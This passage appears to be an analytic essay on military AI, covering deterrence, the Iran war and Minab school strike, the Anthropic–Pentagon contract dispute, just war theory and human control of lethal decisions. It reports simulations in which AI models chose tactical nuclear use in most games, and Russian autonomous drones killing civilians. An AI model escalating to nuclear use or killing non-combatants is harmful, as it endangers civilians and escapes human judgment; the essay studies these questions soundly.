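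New weapons can deter deliberate war and still raise the total risk of war if they make accidental war more likely. Boyle's case for deterrence concerns only deliberate war. Suppose the weapons cut the yearly chance of a deliberate war from 2% to 1% but add a 2% chance of an accidental one. The total risk rises from 2% to about 3%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

There are good replies to Scharre. Warships have had automatic modes for shooting down missiles since the 1980s, and these have not started a war, although Patriot air-defense batteries hit friendly forces in 2003. A large fleet of cheap boats also does not have to make decisions at machine speed, and commanders can still choose when it attacks. Distance gives them some time too. Scharre himself expected an exchange of missiles to take hours, and thought warfare too fast for human control might be 30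 or 40 years away.

But jamming is already pushing armies in that direction. Arquilla reports that Ukrainian drones now use AI to complete an attack when the Russians block the radio link. He also cites Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who ran 21 simulated nuclear crises with three leading AI models. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and made strategic nuclear threats in 76%. A game with no real victims is weak evidence about a real crisis, and a boat that steers itself is very different from a chatbot making a president's decisions. Still, the results are a good reason to keep such models away from decisions about escalation.

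### The Iran war as a test

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, about three days before Boyle interviewed Karp. She asked him what the war meant for the future of the West. Karp replied that America now had a deterrent capability no other country seemed to have, and later said the country had regained it within the past year. He cited the earlier American strikes on Iran (Operation Midnight Hammer), the operation in Venezuela, and the first days of the new war. He partly credited Project Maven, which his company works on. Boyle did not press him on the claim.

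Five months later, Arquilla came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The bombing had "clearly failed to cow Tehran into submission," he wrote, and AI had not fixed an old weakness of air power. He listed earlier air campaigns that failed to win wars on their own, including those in Korea and Vietnam. He acknowledged that 78 days of bombing contributed to Serbia's withdrawal from Kosovo in 1999. In Afghanistan in 2001, the Taliban fell only after American aircraft switched to supporting local fighters on the ground.

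AI did help the military attack faster. In the opening weeks, the military hit about 500 targets a day, which Arquilla calculates as just under three minutes per target. That is an average across the whole campaign, so teams working at the same time would each have had longer. He still thinks the rush contributed to terrible mistakes, including a strike on a school that killed 120 children. The Air Force hopes eventually to reach 1,000 targets an hour.

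Neither man's evidence settles whether American weapons deter China. Arquilla shows that bombing did not make Iran give in, but forcing a government to yield is harder than persuading one not to attack. Karp shows that the United States can hit targets very effectively, but he had no evidence of what leaders in Beijing or Moscow concluded from it. Successful deterrence is also hard to observe, because no attack takes place.

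The war exposes a gap in Boyle's premise, because the United States and Israel had the better weapons and started it. In the model, superior weapons raise the owner's chance of success and reduce its losses, so they can tempt the owner to attack as well as deter its rivals. Boyle's argument therefore depends on American leaders using their advantage with restraint.

Her two aims, preventing wars and shortening them, can also conflict, because weapons that favor the defender may prevent some wars but lengthen the ones that happen anyway. Cheap drones have helped Ukraine stop Russian advances, which should make other countries less confident about invading their neighbors. But the war was still going on when Arquilla wrote, more than four years after the invasion.

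Arquilla criticizes strategic bombing but is enthusiastic about autonomous drones that support troops and ships. The Iran war is therefore much better evidence against Karp's claim than against Boyle's case for cheap weapons. Her firm, a16z, is cautious about what those weapons can do by themselves. It published an article warning that procurement reforms "will not solve deterrence on their own" and calling for more submarines and munitions factories as well as cheap drones.

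### Whether companies may set limits: the Anthropic dispute

If the government needs talent from private companies, those companies can bargain over how it uses their work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025 and prohibited two uses of Claude: "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." Rosen writes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, a commentary published by Oxford University, that the administration accepted these restrictions at first. But in January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

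Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events as described in a later court opinion. On February 24 Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept the new term within three days. Anthropic refused. On March 3 Hegseth declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk, and on March 6 the Pentagon ordered Claude removed within 180 days. Rosen notes that the government had previously used this power against vendors linked to foreign adversaries, such as China's Huawei.

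That same week, Boyle told Karp that America's adversaries were watching "contracting wars that are playing out in press releases," and asked how the country could still win the AI race. She did not name a company or take a side in her question. Rosen agrees that rivals were watching, and reports that Chinese state-affiliated commentators took the quarrel as proof that their own system works better. But Rosen blames the quarrel on the lack of American laws governing military AI, which left a company and a government department to fight over the rules in a contract.

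Karp said much more bluntly that politicians of both parties would want to nationalize AI companies that took away white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military. He had a stake in the matter. Gioino (2026) explains in *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company* that Palantir's platform relied on models such as Claude, and that losing Claude could mean costly changes in the middle of a contract. Karp may be right about the politics, but that would make refusal risky for a company without making it wrong. Nationalization would also bring the United States closer to the compelled labor that Boyle attributes to dictatorships, though American engineers could still quit.

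The Pentagon has a serious argument. A missile manufacturer does not choose the targets, and voters can remove a government but not a software supplier. An AI maker also has unusual power over its product after the sale. The appeals court that sided with Hegseth thought he reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorized work. The same reasoning could apply to any weapon whose maker can update its code, including the boats and drones that Boyle's firm finances.

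Anthropic answers that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and a model's developer may be the first to know its faults. Anthropic's restrictions had not stopped the military from using Claude in the war. According to Gioino, the Pentagon confirmed that Claude was key to preparing the strikes on Iran. OpenAI then accepted the "any lawful purposes" clause but reportedly obtained limits on the same two uses. The dispute therefore seems to have been more about who could forbid military uses of AI than about what those uses would be.

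A third possibility is for Congress to decide. FAI's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026) contains a letter in which former military leaders, a former CIA director and John O'Farrell, once a general partner at Boyle's firm, ask it to do so. A law would be more legitimate than a company's terms of service and would bind every supplier equally. But passing one would be slow, and the Pentagon is already buying AI.

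The courts have divided over Hegseth's actions against Anthropic, partly because he acted under two different laws. On August 27 a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. She also blocked his order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on November 20 that the court would probably agree to.

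As of December 2026, the Pentagon is allowed to keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, unless the full court steps in. Anthropic can keep its restrictions but loses the military's business, and it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars.

The result is mixed for Boyle's argument about talent. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers. One company's refusal was evidently not enough to lose "the battle of the future." But if other companies conclude that a disagreement with the Pentagon could ruin them, some will stay away from defense, and the Pentagon will have driven off the people Boyle says it needs.

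## How she answers ethical objections

Boyle has given three answers to people who think it wrong to build AI-enabled weapons. At the October 2024 conference, in Mathews's paraphrase, she said that new technology lets the American military be more precise and do less harm to civilians. In a July 2026 post on X about an op-ed she had written with Trae Stephens, a cofounder of Anduril, she argued that just war principles can govern new weapons, and that if America abstains, its adversaries will wage war on their own terms. This account of the last two answers is based on her post, which leaves much unexplained.

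### Precise weapons and civilian harm

Boyle is at least right that precise weapons protect bystanders, which they do in two ways. First, they land closer to their aim point, and the area at risk from a miss grows with the square of the distance. A missile that lands within 5 meters of its aim point threatens about a hundredth of the area that one landing within 50 meters does. Second, an attacker who expects to hit can use a smaller warhead and fire fewer missiles.

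But a perfectly aimed missile kills whoever is at the aim point, so if someone has picked the wrong building, better aim makes the mistake deadlier.

Suppose a military carries out 1,000 strikes. Each strike on a correct target kills one bystander on average, and 1 strike in 100 hits a wrong target and kills 50 civilians. About 1,500 civilians die, a third of them in strikes on wrong targets. If more precise weapons cut bystander deaths by four-fifths, the total falls to about 700. But if faster targeting also raises the number of strikes to 3,000, with the same share of wrong targets, about 2,100 civilians die. With these invented figures, more precise weapons no longer reduce total civilian deaths once the military strikes a little more than twice as often.

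Boyle could reply that faster strikes end wars sooner, so the total need not rise. The Iran war casts some doubt on this, since *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still attacking American forces in late November.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of that war, American forces hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles hit the school and killed 157 people, including 123 children. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. O'Connor gives 156 dead, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media claimed 182 deaths. The New York Times (2026) found signs of a precision strike in satellite images and videos,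 so the missiles seem to have gone where the military aimed them.

The building had once been part of a neighboring Revolutionary Guard naval base. Between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off, painted brightly and given playgrounds, but the Defense Intelligence Agency still labeled it a military target, according to Just Security. An analyst's 2019 note about the site never reached the targeting database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency," officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's targeting platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

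People disagree about how much AI contributed. In March, officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argued that AI might have prevented the disaster, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school. By October, people involved in the military's internal review had told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site and that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts. Palantir, which supplies Maven's software, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

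These accounts may be compatible. If the record was already wrong, Maven could have worked as designed and still passed the error on. Bloomberg's sources said Maven cut the time needed to list targets from hours to minutes, which may also have left less time for anyone to notice the mistake.

The Pentagon has still not published its findings. Investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, and an official quoted by Egypt Independent said the delay was because the failures went back years and needed more examination. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. The elections were on November 3, and the findings were still unreleased when O'Connor's article appeared on November 26.

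The Minab school strike shows that Boyle's precision argument is incomplete. It offers little evidence about autonomous weapons, because the missiles did not select the target and people reportedly made the final decision. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up these errors. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them." Some targeting experts want software to check each target against public services such as Google Maps and refer anything unusual to a person. Companies like those Boyle funds could build this check, which would support her claim more than improving weapons' accuracy would.

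### What just war theory requires

Just war theory is a tradition of moral principles about when a state may go to war and how it must fight. In her post, Boyle names four of them: proportionality, right intention, legitimate authority and last resort. She does not list discrimination, the rule that soldiers may attack enemy fighters but not civilians, though much of the debate about autonomous weapons centers on it. The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian outlet, lists Boyle's four principles along with discrimination and just cause, which limits war to resisting real aggression.

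A drone that finds an enemy soldier in a trench must determine whether he is surrendering. The laws of war protect a soldier who has surrendered, much as they protect a civilian.

| Principle | What it requires | What it tells the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate authority | A government, rather than a private group, decides to fight | Nothing about this soldier |
| Right intention | The war is not for conquest or revenge | Nothing about this soldier |
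| Last resort | Leaders have genuinely tried peaceful remedies | Nothing, since the war has begun |
| Proportionality | The harm is not excessive for what the force achieves | Killing him achieves nothing if he has given up, but the drone must first know that he has |
| Discrimination | Soldiers attack only people who are still fighting | Hold fire if he is surrendering |

A war could satisfy all four of Boyle's principles even if its drones killed people trying to surrender. Three of the four mainly concern a government's decision to go to war, so they constrain presidents much more than weapons. She may well also accept the principle of discrimination between legitimate targets and everyone else, since her concern for civilians makes little sense without it. But she would need that principle to show that just war theory can govern an autonomous weapon, and it is the hardest of the five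 principles to turn into software.

The Patriot Post's *Can a Machine Fight a Just War?* describes how hard it can be to tell whether a person running toward a checkpoint is attacking or fleeing. Soldiers sometimes notice a raised hand at the last second. A drone's software would have to turn its camera images into something like a probability, and someone would have to decide in advance how much doubt is too much.

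Suppose a drone's engineers treat killing a surrendering soldier as nine times as bad as letting an attacker go. The drone should then fire only if it estimates the chance that the soldier is surrendering at below 10%. If an attacker threatens troops nearby, letting him go might be three times as bad as before, and the limit rises to 25%. A cheap drone alone over a trench has no crew to protect, so it can wait where a frightened soldier might shoot. This is a good argument for attritable weapons, which are cheap enough to lose in combat, and Boyle could develop it further.

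The drone's percentages have to be accurate, though, and they are least reliable in situations unlike those it was trained on. An enemy who learns that drones spare anyone with raised hands may fake surrender, which would push commanders to accept a higher risk of killing soldiers who are really surrendering. A drone also cannot take prisoners, so someone has to collect the soldiers it spares.

Some philosophers agree with Boyle that the tradition can cope with new weapons. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, a 2023 paper from scholars at Georgetown and the University of Iowa, accepts that states may invest in such weapons to protect their people, but adds two duties that apply before any war starts. The first is to test a weapon rigorously before deploying it, keep testing as the software and surroundings change, and expand its unsupervised tasks slowly, as hospitals do with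 junior doctors. The second is to avoid frightening rivals into deploying untested weapons of their own, so the paper warns against talk of an "AI arms race" or a decisive advantage.

Boyle's program fits awkwardly with both duties. She wants companies to go from making 1 weapon to making 10,000 as quickly as possible, and she publicly asks how America can win the AI race. She could answer that rivals react more to American weapons production than to American speeches, and she would probably be right. But by the paper's standard, the way she argues for the weapons makes them harder to justify.

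### If the United States abstains

Boyle's third answer is that refusing to build these weapons would not keep them out of war, because adversaries would use them anyway. A Russian attack described in *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) is evidence for this. On July 6, 2026, Russian drones beyond their operators' control attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Engineers had trained the drones' software to find fuel canisters, and the drones had identified some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near three civilians running for shelter, killing all of them. Moffett calls this the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians and thinks that treating every fuel canister as a target was probably a war crime.

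American restraint would not have saved those three people. But the attack also shows what Boyle's critics fear, since a canister at a petrol station may have nothing to do with an army.

Charles Camosy, a Catholic moral theologian, takes up the same argument in *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* (Washington Examiner, 2026). His column appeared a month after Boyle's post but does not name her, and neither do the other critics discussed here. Camosy concedes that a country that gives up autonomous weapons may lose ground to Russia, China or armed groups, but argues that some actions are wrong even when they work, citing the bombings of Dresden and Hiroshima. He also points to landmines, which many countries restricted through diplomacy.

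Just war theory supports Camosy's general principle, since an enemy who shoots prisoners does not give anyone else permission to do so. Boyle's third answer is therefore a strong reason to build the weapons only if they are permissible to begin with. Otherwise, it shows only how much a country would lose by doing the right thing. It also leaves open which weapons to build. The United States could match Russia's numbers with drones that need a person's approval to fire, although jamming would make them less useful.

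### Whether a human must decide

Boyle does not appear to have said in her interviews whether a human must approve each lethal strike. All three of her answers fit either view. A precise weapon can be fully autonomous or entirely under human control, and American policy allows both.

Camosy objects to ASIMOV, a Pentagon research program developing benchmarks for the ethical difficulty of tasks that the military might give to autonomous systems. He describes it as an attempt to score how likely a target is to be a civilian and whether a number of civilian deaths would be "worth it." He argues that judgments about civilian immunity and proportionality "absolutely require a human being," even if such scores reduced mistakes.

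His column mostly asserts this, but Andrew Walker, a Southern Baptist ethicist, gives a reason in National Review's *Machines Should Not Decide Who Dies in War* (2026). He argues that killing justly requires recognizing the enemy as a person who can answer for his actions, and that only another person can recognize him this way. Soldiers also feel the weight of killing, which restrains them. Walker would let AI find targets and analyze intelligence, but not authorize a death.

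*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2022 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues nearly the opposite. It holds that a state should not expose its soldiers to needless danger or psychological harm. If autonomous weapons are the only feasible way to reduce those risks, the post argues, the state has a duty to use them, provided that they obey the laws of war as well as human-operated weapons do on average. The post lists handling surrender correctly among the requirements.

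This condition is hard to meet, and an average can hide a new danger. Drones running the same software may all make the same mistake at the same time, whereas human pilots make different ones. Bo (2025) also doubts that autonomous weapons will target the right people more accurately than humans do, and considers the comparison between humans and machines flawed.

The deeper disagreement is about why human judgment matters. A drone might wrongly kill half as many surrendering soldiers as human pilots do. If judgment matters because it prevents wrongful deaths, that drone is better, and forbidding it would lead to more of them. Walker and Camosy would still forbid it. Their position is consistent, but they owe an explanation to the soldiers whom the drone would have spared. It is also less attractive when an officer spends only a few minutes on a list that software compiled, because the officer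 can hardly recognize anyone on it as a person.

Camosy supports a bipartisan bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, that would require meaningful human control. For five years, it would also require the military to verify AI-selected targets against a source that does not use AI. This check would help only if the second source were independent and up to date. The outdated record at Minab came from the military's own intelligence database, which suggests how the check could fail.

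### Who is responsible for a mistake

If a drone kills a surrendering soldier, blame could fall on the commander who launched it, the official who approved it or the engineer who set its limits. Scholars worry that nobody will be fully responsible, a problem they call the "responsibility gap." In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) thinks most attempts to close the gap are misdirected because they concentrate on whether a system complies with the law, and a lawful act can still be unethical. She sees responsibility as a relation between people, in which those who use force must answer to the people it affects. In her view, software that treats those people as data points gradually weakens that relation. This adds to her criticism that venture capital has led the Pentagon to value speed and scale, because a military with those priorities will have less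 time to consider anyone as a person.

*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) adds that humans will always have some role in autonomous warfare, but that their role will probably change in ways that make war less humane. Keeping a human somewhere in the process is therefore not enough to reassure these critics.

Filler (2026) replies in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that responsibility remains with the humans who decide when and how to use force, whatever tools they have. Human decisions in war were never transparent either, and armies still held commanders accountable for them. Bo likewise disputes that mistakes in war always leave a gap in accountability, whether or not AI caused them.

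Filler's answer is sensible as a rule, but it worked poorly in practice at Minab. The retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final call there. Yet responsibility could lie with the analysts who did not update the record, the officials who ignored warnings, the staff who trusted Maven or the people who cut the civilian-harm team. Nine months later, the public does not know how the Pentagon divides the blame. Boyle's principle of legitimate authority would have to require more explanation than this to restrain anyone, because citizens cannot hold a government responsible for a decision it will not explain.

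### Pope Leo XIV and his Catholic critics

Boyle bases her second answer on just war theory, which Pope Leo XIV had recently called "now outdated" in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a formal letter on Catholic teaching. *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI* (Albert, 2026) quotes the main passages. Leo keeps a right to self-defense "in the strictest sense" but says that people have too often used the theory to justify any kind of war. He thinks humanity now has better tools, such as dialogue and diplomacy. Separately, he rules out entrusting lethal decisions to artificial systems and warns that AI will lower the threshold for violence by making war faster and more impersonal.

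Other Christian writers have defended just war theory. In The Tablet's *Just war in the age of AI* (2026), Tobias Winright and four colleagues point out that calling it outdated does not settle when self-defense permits armed force. Anyone who allows some defensive wars needs a test to tell them from the rest, and that test would probably resemble just war theory. The Washington Stand argues that abuse of the theory is a reason to apply its principles more strictly, just as people keep contract law even though some break contracts.

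These replies help Boyle only with Leo's first objection. His rule against machines making lethal decisions does not depend on whether just war theory is outdated, and a firm believer in the theory could accept the rule.

His warning about the threshold for violence is also a problem for Boyle's own principle that war should be a last resort. The prospect of dead soldiers gives leaders a strong reason to try everything else first, and uncrewed boats and drones weaken that reason. They save the lives of sailors who would otherwise have gone, which matters a great deal, but they may also make it easier for a president to start a war.

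Albert's position is close to Boyle's, though he published his essay the day before her op-ed and was not responding to it. He agrees with Pope Leo that every human life has dignity, and argues that democracies must be prepared to use AI responsibly in war to protect that dignity. He therefore wants to continue developing military AI, with "much better, stronger guardrails." Boyle's post offers principles, which would become guardrails only if someone turned them into tests that a weapon can fail, such as a test of how often it recognizes a surrender.
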